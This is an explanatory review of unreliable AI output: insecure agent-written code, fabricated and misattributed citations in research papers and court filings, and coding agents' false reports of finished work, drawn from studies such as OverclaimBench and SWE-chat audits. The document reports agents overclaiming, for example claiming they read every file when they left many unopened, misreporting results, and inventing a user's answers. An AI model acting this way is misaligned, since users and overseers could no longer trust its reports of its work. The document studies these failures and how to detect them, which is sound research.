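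Asking for a security review partly helps. When Mousavi and colleagues added this request to the end of the developers' chats, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard, but only 42% of the missing name checks. It did not mention several of the flaws in the Google task. Only two developers had deliberately raised security in their own prompts. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews with 15 professional engineers and observation of their work, describes a shift from thinking about security while writing code to thinking about it while reviewing code.

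Recent agents still have the problem when they work alone. Wu and colleagues took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one and asked six leading agents to rewrite it. The instructions described what the software should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests then ran the program to check whether it worked and whether attacks on it succeeded. The researchers ran the code because many older tests only inspected its text, and a program could sometimes pass those by including a particular comment.

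Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the programs worked. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of tasks, so for every agent, about two thirds or more of the working programs were insecure. An earlier benchmark, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), likewise found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of working programs. These percentages do not apply to code in general, because Wu and colleagues chose places where developers had already made a security mistake and favored difficult cases.

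### What review, type checkers and monitoring catch

Besides testing their code, professional software teams have other people review it, use a type checker to look for mismatched kinds of data before it runs, and set up monitoring tools that raise an alarm if it goes wrong in use. These checks stop many faults before a customer sees them, but they work much better on some types of fault than on others.

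| Fault | Type checker | Code review | Production monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error replaced by a default | No | Yes, if the reviewer asks what happens after a failure | Only if the code also records the error |
| Code that fits only the examples | No | Obvious cases | Only if new inputs cause visible errors |
| Unhandled condition | Some missing values | If the reviewer knows what the data can contain | Crashes, but not plausible wrong results |
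| Security flaw | Rarely | If the reviewer knows the type of flaw | Some attacks, but seldom the flaw itself |
| Broken business rule | No | If the reviewer knows the rule | Only if someone has turned the rule into an automatic check |

Type checkers are good at finding calls to functions that do not exist and values of the wrong type, but they don't check whether a valid operation is the right one. In the revenue example, a strict type checker would have required the function to handle a missing currency, and skipping the order would have met that requirement.

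METR's study is good evidence for human review, since the maintainers found functional faults in patches that had passed the tests. But they knew the projects well and could earn a bonus for careful reviews. Ordinary review is less dependable. In Tufano and colleagues' collection, one developer who corrected a call to the wrong function blamed both Copilot and "my poor review skills".

AI reviewers have missed such faults too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studied seven systems of AI agents on security-related programming tasks. In 170 of 1,030 runs, the code passed the functional checks but was still insecure. Some of the systems included a reviewer agent, which did not stop the flaw in these cases. In one case, a planning agent omitted a restriction on which files a user could open, a second agent wrote the code without it, and the reviewer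 approved the code after checking only that it was complete. All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, so newer reviewers may do better.

Automatic security scanners help find flaws that have a recognizable pattern. Bai and colleagues used automated checks to flag 252 programs as suspicious, and manual review confirmed 170 of them. They could not tell how many flaws the checks had missed. Mousavi and colleagues tried a scanner on the encrypted-connection task, but it missed the relevant mistakes. They knew of no tool that could check the Google task, so they had to review all the code by hand.

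Production monitoring works best when faults cause visible breakdowns. Tufano and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that internal Amazon documents had linked a series of serious outages partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Outages are hard to miss, and a large company has the staff and records to investigate them. A slightly low revenue figure is easier to miss, but an accountant can catch it by comparing it with payments received, or an automatic alert can flag that the report and the shop's database contain different numbers of orders.

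Many people who now make software have none of these protections. In vibe coding, the user describes what a program should do and an agent writes the code. Wu and colleagues note that these users check whether the program works but rarely read the code.

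## Fabricated citations and how rarely they are checked

Anyone can look up a citation to check an assistant's answer, whereas a fault in a program may be in code that the user never reads. But citations also make an answer look well supported to readers who don't check them. If the people who rate answers during training don't check them either, they can rate an answer with an invented source as highly as one with a real source.

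### Kinds of false citation

Some cited sources do not exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a paper, accepted by a major language technology conference in 2025, that cites an article called "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback" in a real journal. The article does not exist, and the link in the reference opens a paper about something else.

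Other citations point to a real source but give the wrong authors, year or DOI. Readers can often still find the source, so these mistakes usually do less harm.

A citation can also be correct in every detail and still not support the claim. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, describe two examples from Google's AI summaries. One summary listed higher government spending and lower taxes as ways to fight inflation, but cited an article about fighting deflation. The other gave 19 to 26 as the age range for a tetanus booster every ten years, but the article it cited recommended the booster for a much wider range. A reader could spot the inflation mistake from the cited article's title, but would have to read the vaccine article to spot the other.

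| Fault | What a reader has to do | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Search for its title | Low, unless the source is obscure |
| The details are wrong | Find the source and compare its authors, date and identifier | Low to moderate |
| The source does not support the claim | Find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim | High, and sometimes requires expertise |

An assistant that searches for real documents before it answers should invent fewer sources, but it can still misreport the ones it finds. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools that work this way hallucinated, or presented false information as fact, at rates of 17% to 33%.

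### How often people check

Browsing records suggest that people rarely open the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the browsing in March 2025 of 900 US adults who had agreed to install an app that tracked the pages they visited. Their Google searches produced an AI summary 12,593 times. They clicked a source link in the summary on 1% of visits to results pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

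The 1% figure is only a rough measure of checking. Many searches are too trivial to need checking, and some people who click a link just want to read more. Pew's researchers also reran the March searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some participants may have seen different results.

People check references more often when asked to judge an answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references received the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and was high even for Qwen, whose references the researchers had rated the least accurate. The percentages are imprecise with so few participants, but the students left most references unopened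 even though they had been told to assess accuracy.

The rate also depends on what researchers count. In Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Of these, 197 saw answers with citations, and the website recorded when they hovered over one, which displayed its web address. They did this for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%, but 83 of the 197 people, or 42%, did it at least once.

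In a survey, 42% of these people could therefore say they had checked a source, while a log would show checking for less than 10% of answers. This is one way surveys can show much more checking than logs do, even if everyone answers honestly. The figure per answer is more useful for estimating how many false citations users find.

Most answers also cite several sources. Suppose each answer cites five, one of them invented, and users look at one source at random in 10% of answers. They will see the invented source in only 2% of all answers. They would still have to recognize the problem, and they can seldom tell from a web address alone that a real source doesn't support a claim.

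### Trust in answers with bad citations

Li and Aral tested whether bad links make people trust an answer less. In spring 2024 they showed 4,927 US adults nine answers from Google's AI summaries, randomly assigning each person to one version of the page. One group of 814 saw the answers without references, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable references. Participants rated each answer on several seven-point scales, including accuracy and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

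Adding references raised the average score by 0.09 points. The effect was small but statistically significant.

For seven of the answers, the researchers also prepared a version with one bad link. In five of them they replaced a valid link with a broken one, and in the other two with a link to an irrelevant page. Each person in the references group saw three of these altered answers and four unaltered ones. (The researchers left the inflation and vaccine answers out of this comparison because their references were already faulty.)

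The bad links lowered trust by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. They also had no significant effect on how long people spent on the page or how often they clicked. Participants spent the most time on whichever answer they saw first, so Li and Aral checked whether a bad link in that answer lowered trust in it or in later answers, and found no sign that participants had noticed.

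A few people may still have noticed the bad links. If 2% of participants spotted one and lowered their rating by a full point, the average would fall by 0.02. Others may have found a broken link and reasonably decided that the answer was still correct, since its text had not changed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that bad links have little effect on average trust than that nobody notices them.

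Ding and colleagues found that people trusted a GPT-4 chatbot's answers more when they had citations, but trusted random citations less than relevant ones. The website added no links, one link or five links to the answers. Some participants received links from a relevant web search, while others received links chosen at random from those for earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with five links no more than answers with one.

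When participants looked at a random citation, they rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 out of 10 on average. Answers without citations averaged 7.73, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random citations apparently no longer raised trust once participants had looked at them.

The faults were probably easier to notice in Ding and colleagues' experiment than in Li and Aral's. Ding and colleagues gave some participants random links every time, whereas Li and Aral replaced a single link in some of the answers. A glance at a random link's web address could also be enough to show that it had nothing to do with the question.

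Ding and colleagues also found that people gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Checking may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

### Audits of published research

Scientists have more reason to check a citation than someone doing a quick search, because they put their names on the paper and reviewers may know the literature. Many invented references get through anyway. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers, looking for titles that matched no real work. They proceeded as follows:

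1. They extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogs of academic work. They found matches for 95.1% of the references.
2. They used a language model to remove entries that were probably not academic works. This reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54% unmatched.
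4. They looked for the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a matching record or consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title.
5. They tracked the share that was still unmatched over time and compared it with the share before chatbots came into wide use.

The last step is necessary because some real works are missing from every database and software garbles some titles. From 2020 until late 2022, these ordinary errors produced a fairly stable share of unmatched references. The unmatched share then began to rise, most steeply from mid-2024, and Zhao and colleagues use the increase as their estimate of invented references.

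As a made-up example, suppose 0.5% of an archive's references had no match before chatbots and 0.9% have none now. The method attributes the extra 0.4%, or 4,000 references per million, to AI, but it does not show which of the 9,000 unmatched references are invented.

| Archive | Contents | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
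| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming that these trends continued until December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, whose figure is based on a random 10% sample of recent papers.

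The estimate depends on the assumption that ordinary errors stayed constant. It would be too high if, for example, authors had begun to cite more works that the databases do not cover, or if the databases did not yet include some recent publications. But the researchers also found more unmatched references in arXiv papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI use, which supports their explanation.

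The method also cannot detect a real title cited with the wrong authors, and it may accept an invented work once several papers have cited it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references in Google Scholar that they could not link to any real publication but that other papers had already cited.

In 2023 a judge attached an invented case to an opinion as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research services, reproduced the case's full text with links to the other fake cases it cited. According to UNC Law Library, they removed the text within a few days.

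Most affected papers contain only a few invented references, so a reviewer who looks up one or two will probably find nothing wrong. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations in arXiv submissions got past the site's moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

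Topaz, Roguin and colleagues used a different method in *Fabricated citations*, a 2026 audit of biomedical papers in PubMed Central. Badalova and Mayr (2026) explain in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that the team started from the identifiers, such as DOIs, that many references include. If an identifier led to a different work, the team searched for the cited title in several databases, and they checked suspicious references by hand. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

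These figures are much lower than those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that the share of papers with at least one invented reference had risen by two percentage points or more, at least one paper in 50, in every archive. Part of the gap probably comes from the method. Topaz and colleagues verified only the 97.1 million references, out of 125.6 million, that had an identifier, and a model that invents a paper may not supply one. Topaz and colleagues also confirmed individual references, while Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess that includes references nobody could confirm one by one. Both audits found a steep rise, but the true level is much less certain.

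Sakai and colleagues audited all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. Software flagged references to conference papers and preprints whose titles had no close match in the databases it searched. The researchers then examined the 2,950 papers with flagged references and stopped checking each paper once they had confirmed one invented reference in it.

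The researchers confirmed 20 affected papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences, 3.7% of papers were affected. These are minimum figures, because the software checked only some types of reference and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. They note that authors may have copied an invented reference from a search engine or reference manager without using AI themselves. In 2026, ACL's final checks found nonexistent references in more than 100 accepted papers.

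Only a tenth of the flagged papers contained an invented reference, so software cannot yet replace manual checking. Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references, of which 33 had problems. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. The tool with the fewest false alarms still flagged 20 good references and missed 15 bad ones.

None of these audits measures how often assistants invent references. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models hallucinated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they generated. The much lower rates in published papers could mean that authors catch most hallucinated references, or that they still find most of their references without AI.

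### Court filings

In court, someone other than the author has a strong reason to check citations. A lawyer who finds an invented case in an opponent's brief can discredit the brief, and a judge doesn't want to base a ruling on a case that doesn't exist.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York injury lawsuit against an airline. The injured man's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, his lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

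The legal researcher Damien Charlotin collects such cases in a public database. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation in court filings.

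A fake citation enters the database only if somebody notices it, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision through a referral or a search. If the parties settle before the judge rules, or the judge rejects the argument without mentioning the citation, Charlotin may have nothing to find. UNC Law Library likewise warns that its counts include only people who got caught and whose cases a court reported.

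Even counts of detected cases differ by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 cases from the United States, while Lexis had attached its warning about unverifiable citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw a similar one to 797.

About 60% of Charlotin's US cases involved people representing themselves. In the 100 confirmed, suspected and disputed British cases described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), the share was 64%. Lee cautions that these figures do not show whether people representing themselves make more errors than lawyers do. Comparing error rates would also require knowing how many AI-assisted filings each group makes and how closely courts and opponents examine them.

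Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think there are very many cases, all things considered. Better models are a plausible cause, but the counts would also fall if courts discussed fake citations less often, or if more lawyers looked up their cases before filing. Those lookups would catch invented cases but not real ones that a brief misrepresents.

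Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free lookup tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that can show whether a cited case exists. Someone still has to read the case carefully to tell whether it supports the argument. A lawyer can look up every case in a brief fairly quickly, but reading them all may take days.

Misrepresentation is also harder to prove than fabrication. Lawyers often interpret earlier cases in their clients' favor, so an opponent or judge may mistake a false description for an ordinary weak argument, which is a much less plausible explanation for an invented case. If the court rejects the argument without suspecting AI, the incident won't enter the database.

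In an analysis of court incidents through December 2025 on Social Science Space, fabricated citations were the most common type, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. This ranking covers only what courts caught, and misrepresented cases could be more common in the filings themselves. Courts may find many misrepresented cases only because an invented case has already made them suspicious, and a brief that cites only real cases gives them less reason to check. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven instances of misrepresented case law alongside ten of fabricated case law.

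Correcting the obvious errors can make the remaining ones harder to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations in a brief but left the false statements of law in place. After that, nobody could expose the error just by searching for the quoted words.

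## False reports that work is finished

Checking an agent's account of its own work takes longer than looking up a citation, because the user has to go through the record of what the agent did. On a large job, that record can run to hundreds of steps. Suppose an agent has to review 200 files and opens only 150. To find the missing 50, the user has to compare the list of files with every step in the record.

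Users depend more on that message as jobs get longer. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand over a task, come back later to a report, and use it to decide what to inspect and what to accept. Other agents depend on these reports too. An agent that resumes a job from an earlier session may start without the previous conversation and rely on notes about what is already complete. If the notes are wrong, the later work can also go wrong.

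### Three questions about a closing report

1. Did the agent do the task?
2. Is the report true?
3. Did the agent have the facts it needed to write a true report?

An agent can fail at the task and still report truthfully. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to review 240 mathematical proofs. It read 74 of them line by line and told the user that 113 unread proofs were the main gap in its review. An agent can also complete the task and report it falsely. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent added four to-do files to the existing six, then reported a total of 14 instead of 10.

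Smyth and colleagues say an agent overclaims when its final message asserts something that the evidence in its own context contradicts, such as having read a file it never opened, whether or not it meant to mislead. An agent that repeats an error from a faulty manual has made an ordinary mistake rather than overclaimed. An agent that cannot find out whether a program works can still say that it did not test the program.

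### OverclaimBench: reviews of files that agents never opened

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, published in September 2026, to measure how often agents overclaim on long but feasible tasks. In each of its five tasks, the agent has to write a one-page brief based on a large set of files. The researchers planted defects that a careful review of the files should find.

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
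|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for only the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
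| Planning a software team's next work period | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

The study covered 12 models, eight of them commercial and four with openly available weights. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the first three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The files for each task were short enough for every commercial model to handle at once. The prompts did not pressure the agents to hide anything and included an instruction to explain how they had scoped their review.

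A program counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's tool output, so an agent could get credit for a file it had barely looked at. For the incomplete reviews, an LLM judge compared the agent's message and written brief with the list of unopened files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or claimed to have read everything.

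| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | – | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% | 58.2% |

The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent's report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. Across the 12 models, this share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no less likely to produce misleading reports when they had left files unread.

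Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 payments files, reported that it had read all 221, "not a sample", and missed a defect in one of the files it skipped. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statement. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them.

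These figures also limit how much a user can learn from a claim of a full review. Even if every agent that opened all the files claimed a full review, there would be 366 true claims and 409 false ones, so at most 47% of the claims would be true.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Unread material explains most of the difference, and the false claim itself did not cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and only 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete missed the most defects, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. But a user who reads an admission knows that the remaining files still need review.

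An agent can also read a defect and describe it wrongly. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked it to sign off on it. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly in its reports without mentioning the change. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The researchers suggest that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file.

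Getting agents to read more reduces the number of misleading reports, but does not make reports on incomplete work more honest. A further experiment required six of the models either to use subagents (helper agents that each take part of the job) or to work alone, with 600 runs in each condition. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, and misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

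The judge assessed each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or only left out the gap, and both count as misleading. The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation than the judge's inconsistency. Smyth and colleagues made the sets of files large and spread the evidence across them because simpler sets did not reliably produce overclaiming. The 80.4% figure therefore describes demanding reviews and is not an estimate for everyday use. The researchers also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models.

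### What agents admitted when users challenged them

Yang and colleagues (November 2026) studied real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, taken from the public collection *SWE-chat*. They call a claim about an agent's work unfaithful if it is false or if the agent's records do not support it.

The researchers looked for clear examples among problems that others had already flagged in the data. They kept the cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was false or corrected it. They could classify 339 of these claims, and some fit more than one category.

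| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent raised a search limit to 20,000 and told the user to expect all the results, but the search page still requested 100 |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported 14 to-do files when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed silent audio on one component without isolating the cause |
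| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported a new fix as live and healthy, but the health check was for the previous version |

The largest category has three parts. In 110 claims, the agent said something was complete or correct when a required part was missing or wrong. In 71, the work failed under a condition the agent had said it would handle. In the other 56, the agent treated a limited check as proof of something broader. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it in the real program.

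Much of the work in these cases was real, and so were many of the passing tests. One case involved a pull request (a proposal to change a software project) that a contributor had made from a fork (a separate copy of the project).

1. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, and uploaded the result.
2. It reported "Done."
3. The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report.
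4. The agent looked up where the pull request got its code and uploaded the changes again under the expected name. The pull request did not change.
5. The agent discovered that it had uploaded the changes to the main project, while the pull request was tracking the contributor's fork.
6. It uploaded them to the fork and confirmed that the pull request now contained them and had no conflicts.

The 225 tests showed that the code worked, but not where it had gone. The agent could have made its final check before it wrote "Done". The user caught the error because the pull request page displayed the conflicts. There was no such visible sign when another agent reported its fix as "deployed and healthy", because the old version was still running normally.

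Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median was three turns and 5.6 minutes, and the slowest tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times leave out the gaps before the user's next message, when they may have been reading, testing or thinking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, although some users were probably annoyed more by broken software than by the false report.

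### How common unfaithful reports were, and how well software found them

The challenged claims leave out every claim that users accepted, so Yang and colleagues also drew a separate random sample of sessions and took one report from each, 435 in total. One researcher compared the claims with the agent's earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the results. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or it went beyond what the records established, not merely because the agent had run no test.

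The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained one such claim and 100 contained two or more. The researchers could not settle every claim, so some of the remaining 62.76% may also contain unfaithful claims. The sample comes from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and it includes no private company code.

The team then built FaithDetector, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to do this checking. It reads a report and the record of the work that preceded it, picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the record, and gives a verdict with supporting evidence. It has no access to later events, such as a complaint from the user. For comparison, the team gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

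| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% |

The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, and the simple request scored 80.42%. Macro-F1 combines missed claims and false alarms, and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims. In one report, an agent said it had built a list with infinite scrolling, but users had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the false claim and the simple request did not. FaithDetector was sometimes too strict. For example, it flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent had not looked for the file afterward, even though the command normally creates it.

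The results show how closely FaithDetector agrees with the researchers' labels, but both could make the same mistakes. The tool also needs a detailed record of the work. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers could use such a detector to give agents feedback during training, but they warn that agents might learn to evade it, much as the simulated booking assistant got around the filter on its training data.

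### Overselling in 8,600 coding sessions

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) covers about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and the research group's own use of coding agents. Transluce looked for overselling, which it defines as communication that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports. A session counted as overselling only if the agent could easily have given an accurate account. It still counted if the agent corrected itself later.

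An LLM judge, Claude Opus 5, read each session. It rated a case severe if the overselling was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into a live product. Another model then argued against every severe verdict and could overturn it.

Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of its own. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned feature, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each question and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user discovered this only because they did not remember being asked the questions.

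In a milder case, the agent fixed a missing link on a web page. It could not see the page without logging in, but it still listed the link under "Verified working". The link may well have been there, and the user could check at a glance. Including cases like this, Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of its own sessions.

### Why 1.8%, 37% and 80% do not conflict

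The three headline rates count different things.

| Rate | Unit counted | What qualifies | Where the work came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.4% (Smyth and colleagues) | Reviews that left files unread | A false claim of a full review, or no mention of the gap | Five demanding test tasks |
| 37.2% (Yang and colleagues) | Reports, one per session | At least one false or unsupported claim | SWE-chat |
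| 1.8% (Transluce) | Whole sessions | Severe overselling | SWE-chat |

Much of the gap disappears when the unit or the threshold changes. The 80.4% excludes every run in which the agent opened all the files. Of all runs, about 55% produced misleading reports, and 36% produced explicit false claims. Counting milder overselling raises the 1.8% to 34.7%.

That brings Transluce's figure close to the 37.2% for SWE-chat reports, but this doesn't confirm either figure, because Transluce counts sessions rather than individual reports. A session can contain several reports, so it has more chances to include a false one. If a session had three reports, and each independently had a 37% chance of containing an unfaithful claim, about 75% of such sessions would contain at least one. But Transluce's standard is narrower, since it requires that a reasonable user would come away with a false impression and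 that an accurate account was easy to give. Yang and colleagues also count mistaken technical explanations that an agent may have had no easy way to correct.

The measured rate also depends on the sample. With the same judge and instructions, overselling was about six times as common in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. About 78% of the SWE-chat sessions in the overselling analysis used Claude Opus 4.6, which several newer models have since replaced. Transluce found different rates for different models but warns against comparing the models, because people used them for different tasks.

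### What developers report in their system cards

Developers also measure false completion claims and publish some results in system cards, which describe a model's testing at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports how often the model's final account of a training episode contradicted what it had done. On tasks shared by the compared models, the rate was 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Opus 4.6. The classifier used to detect these contradictions flags only clear-cut cases, so the figures are useful for comparing models but understate how often the contradictions occur.

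A test from an earlier Anthropic card shows a larger improvement, according to the technology blog Digital Applied (2026). Models had to summarize a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5.

In OverclaimBench, however, the same Fable 5 model gave misleading reports in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews, or about 75%. This is probably because an unopened file, unlike a failed test, leaves no error message in the record. To report that it skipped a file, the agent has to compare what it did with what the user asked for. Training an agent to mention visible failures may not teach it to make that comparison.

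Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors the company found in coding use.

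Anthropic has also acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. The main agent can tell that it has not checked such a claim, even if it has no evidence that the claim is false.

### Are most of these claims trivial?

Many false reports of finished work are probably minor. Only about one in 19 of the SWE-chat sessions with overselling was severe, and a wrong count of to-do files, for example, doesn't affect the files themselves. Yang and colleagues did not grade the claims in their 435 reports by importance, so the 37.2% includes small slips as well as false assurances that a feature works. Most of the 339 challenged claims were about whether a task had succeeded, but users may have been more likely to challenge claims that mattered to them.

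However, the severe rate probably leaves out some serious cases. Transluce gave its judge only the session and told it to treat a case as not severe if the evidence was unclear. The session often did not show what a skipped test would have caught or what later happened to the code. A false claim about code that had not yet gone live also tended to count as less serious, because a person could still review the code. That review offers less protection if the reviewer relies on the agent's report to decide what to check.

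Small errors can also spread. The wrong to-do count ended up in a file that tracked the project's state, so the agent had to correct both the file and its message. How much a false claim matters depends on what people do with it. A developer may stop looking for a bug because they wrongly believe a fix is live, or release a payments service because they wrongly believe an agent read all 221 of its files.

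## How visibility biases user reports

A developer who wrongly believes that a fix is live has no reason to complain, so the company behind the assistant will hear more about visible failures such as crashes, even if false claims of success are more common. How much this biases the reports depends on what users do between the failure and the report.

### The reporting formula

For any one kind of failure:

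Expected reports = conversations × frequency × P(noticed) × P(blamed on the assistant) × P(submitted)

Frequency is the share of conversations that contain the failure. P(noticed) is the share of those failures that users notice, P(blamed) is the share of noticed failures that users blame on the assistant, and P(submitted) is the share of those blamed on the assistant that users report. Because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, we can multiply them even if people who notice problems are also more likely to complain about them.

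Multiplying the last three factors gives the capture rate, the share of failures of that kind that users report. If users notice 40% of failures, blame the assistant for half of those and report a tenth of the ones they blame on it, the capture rate is 2%. The formula leaves out mistaken complaints about correct answers, which developers also receive.

The legal scholars Felstiner, Abel and Sarat use the same three steps in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* to explain why so few injuries lead to legal disputes. They call the steps naming, blaming and claiming, and describe each as unstable and subjective. The three probabilities also vary with the user, the product and the kind of failure.

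### Noticing the failure

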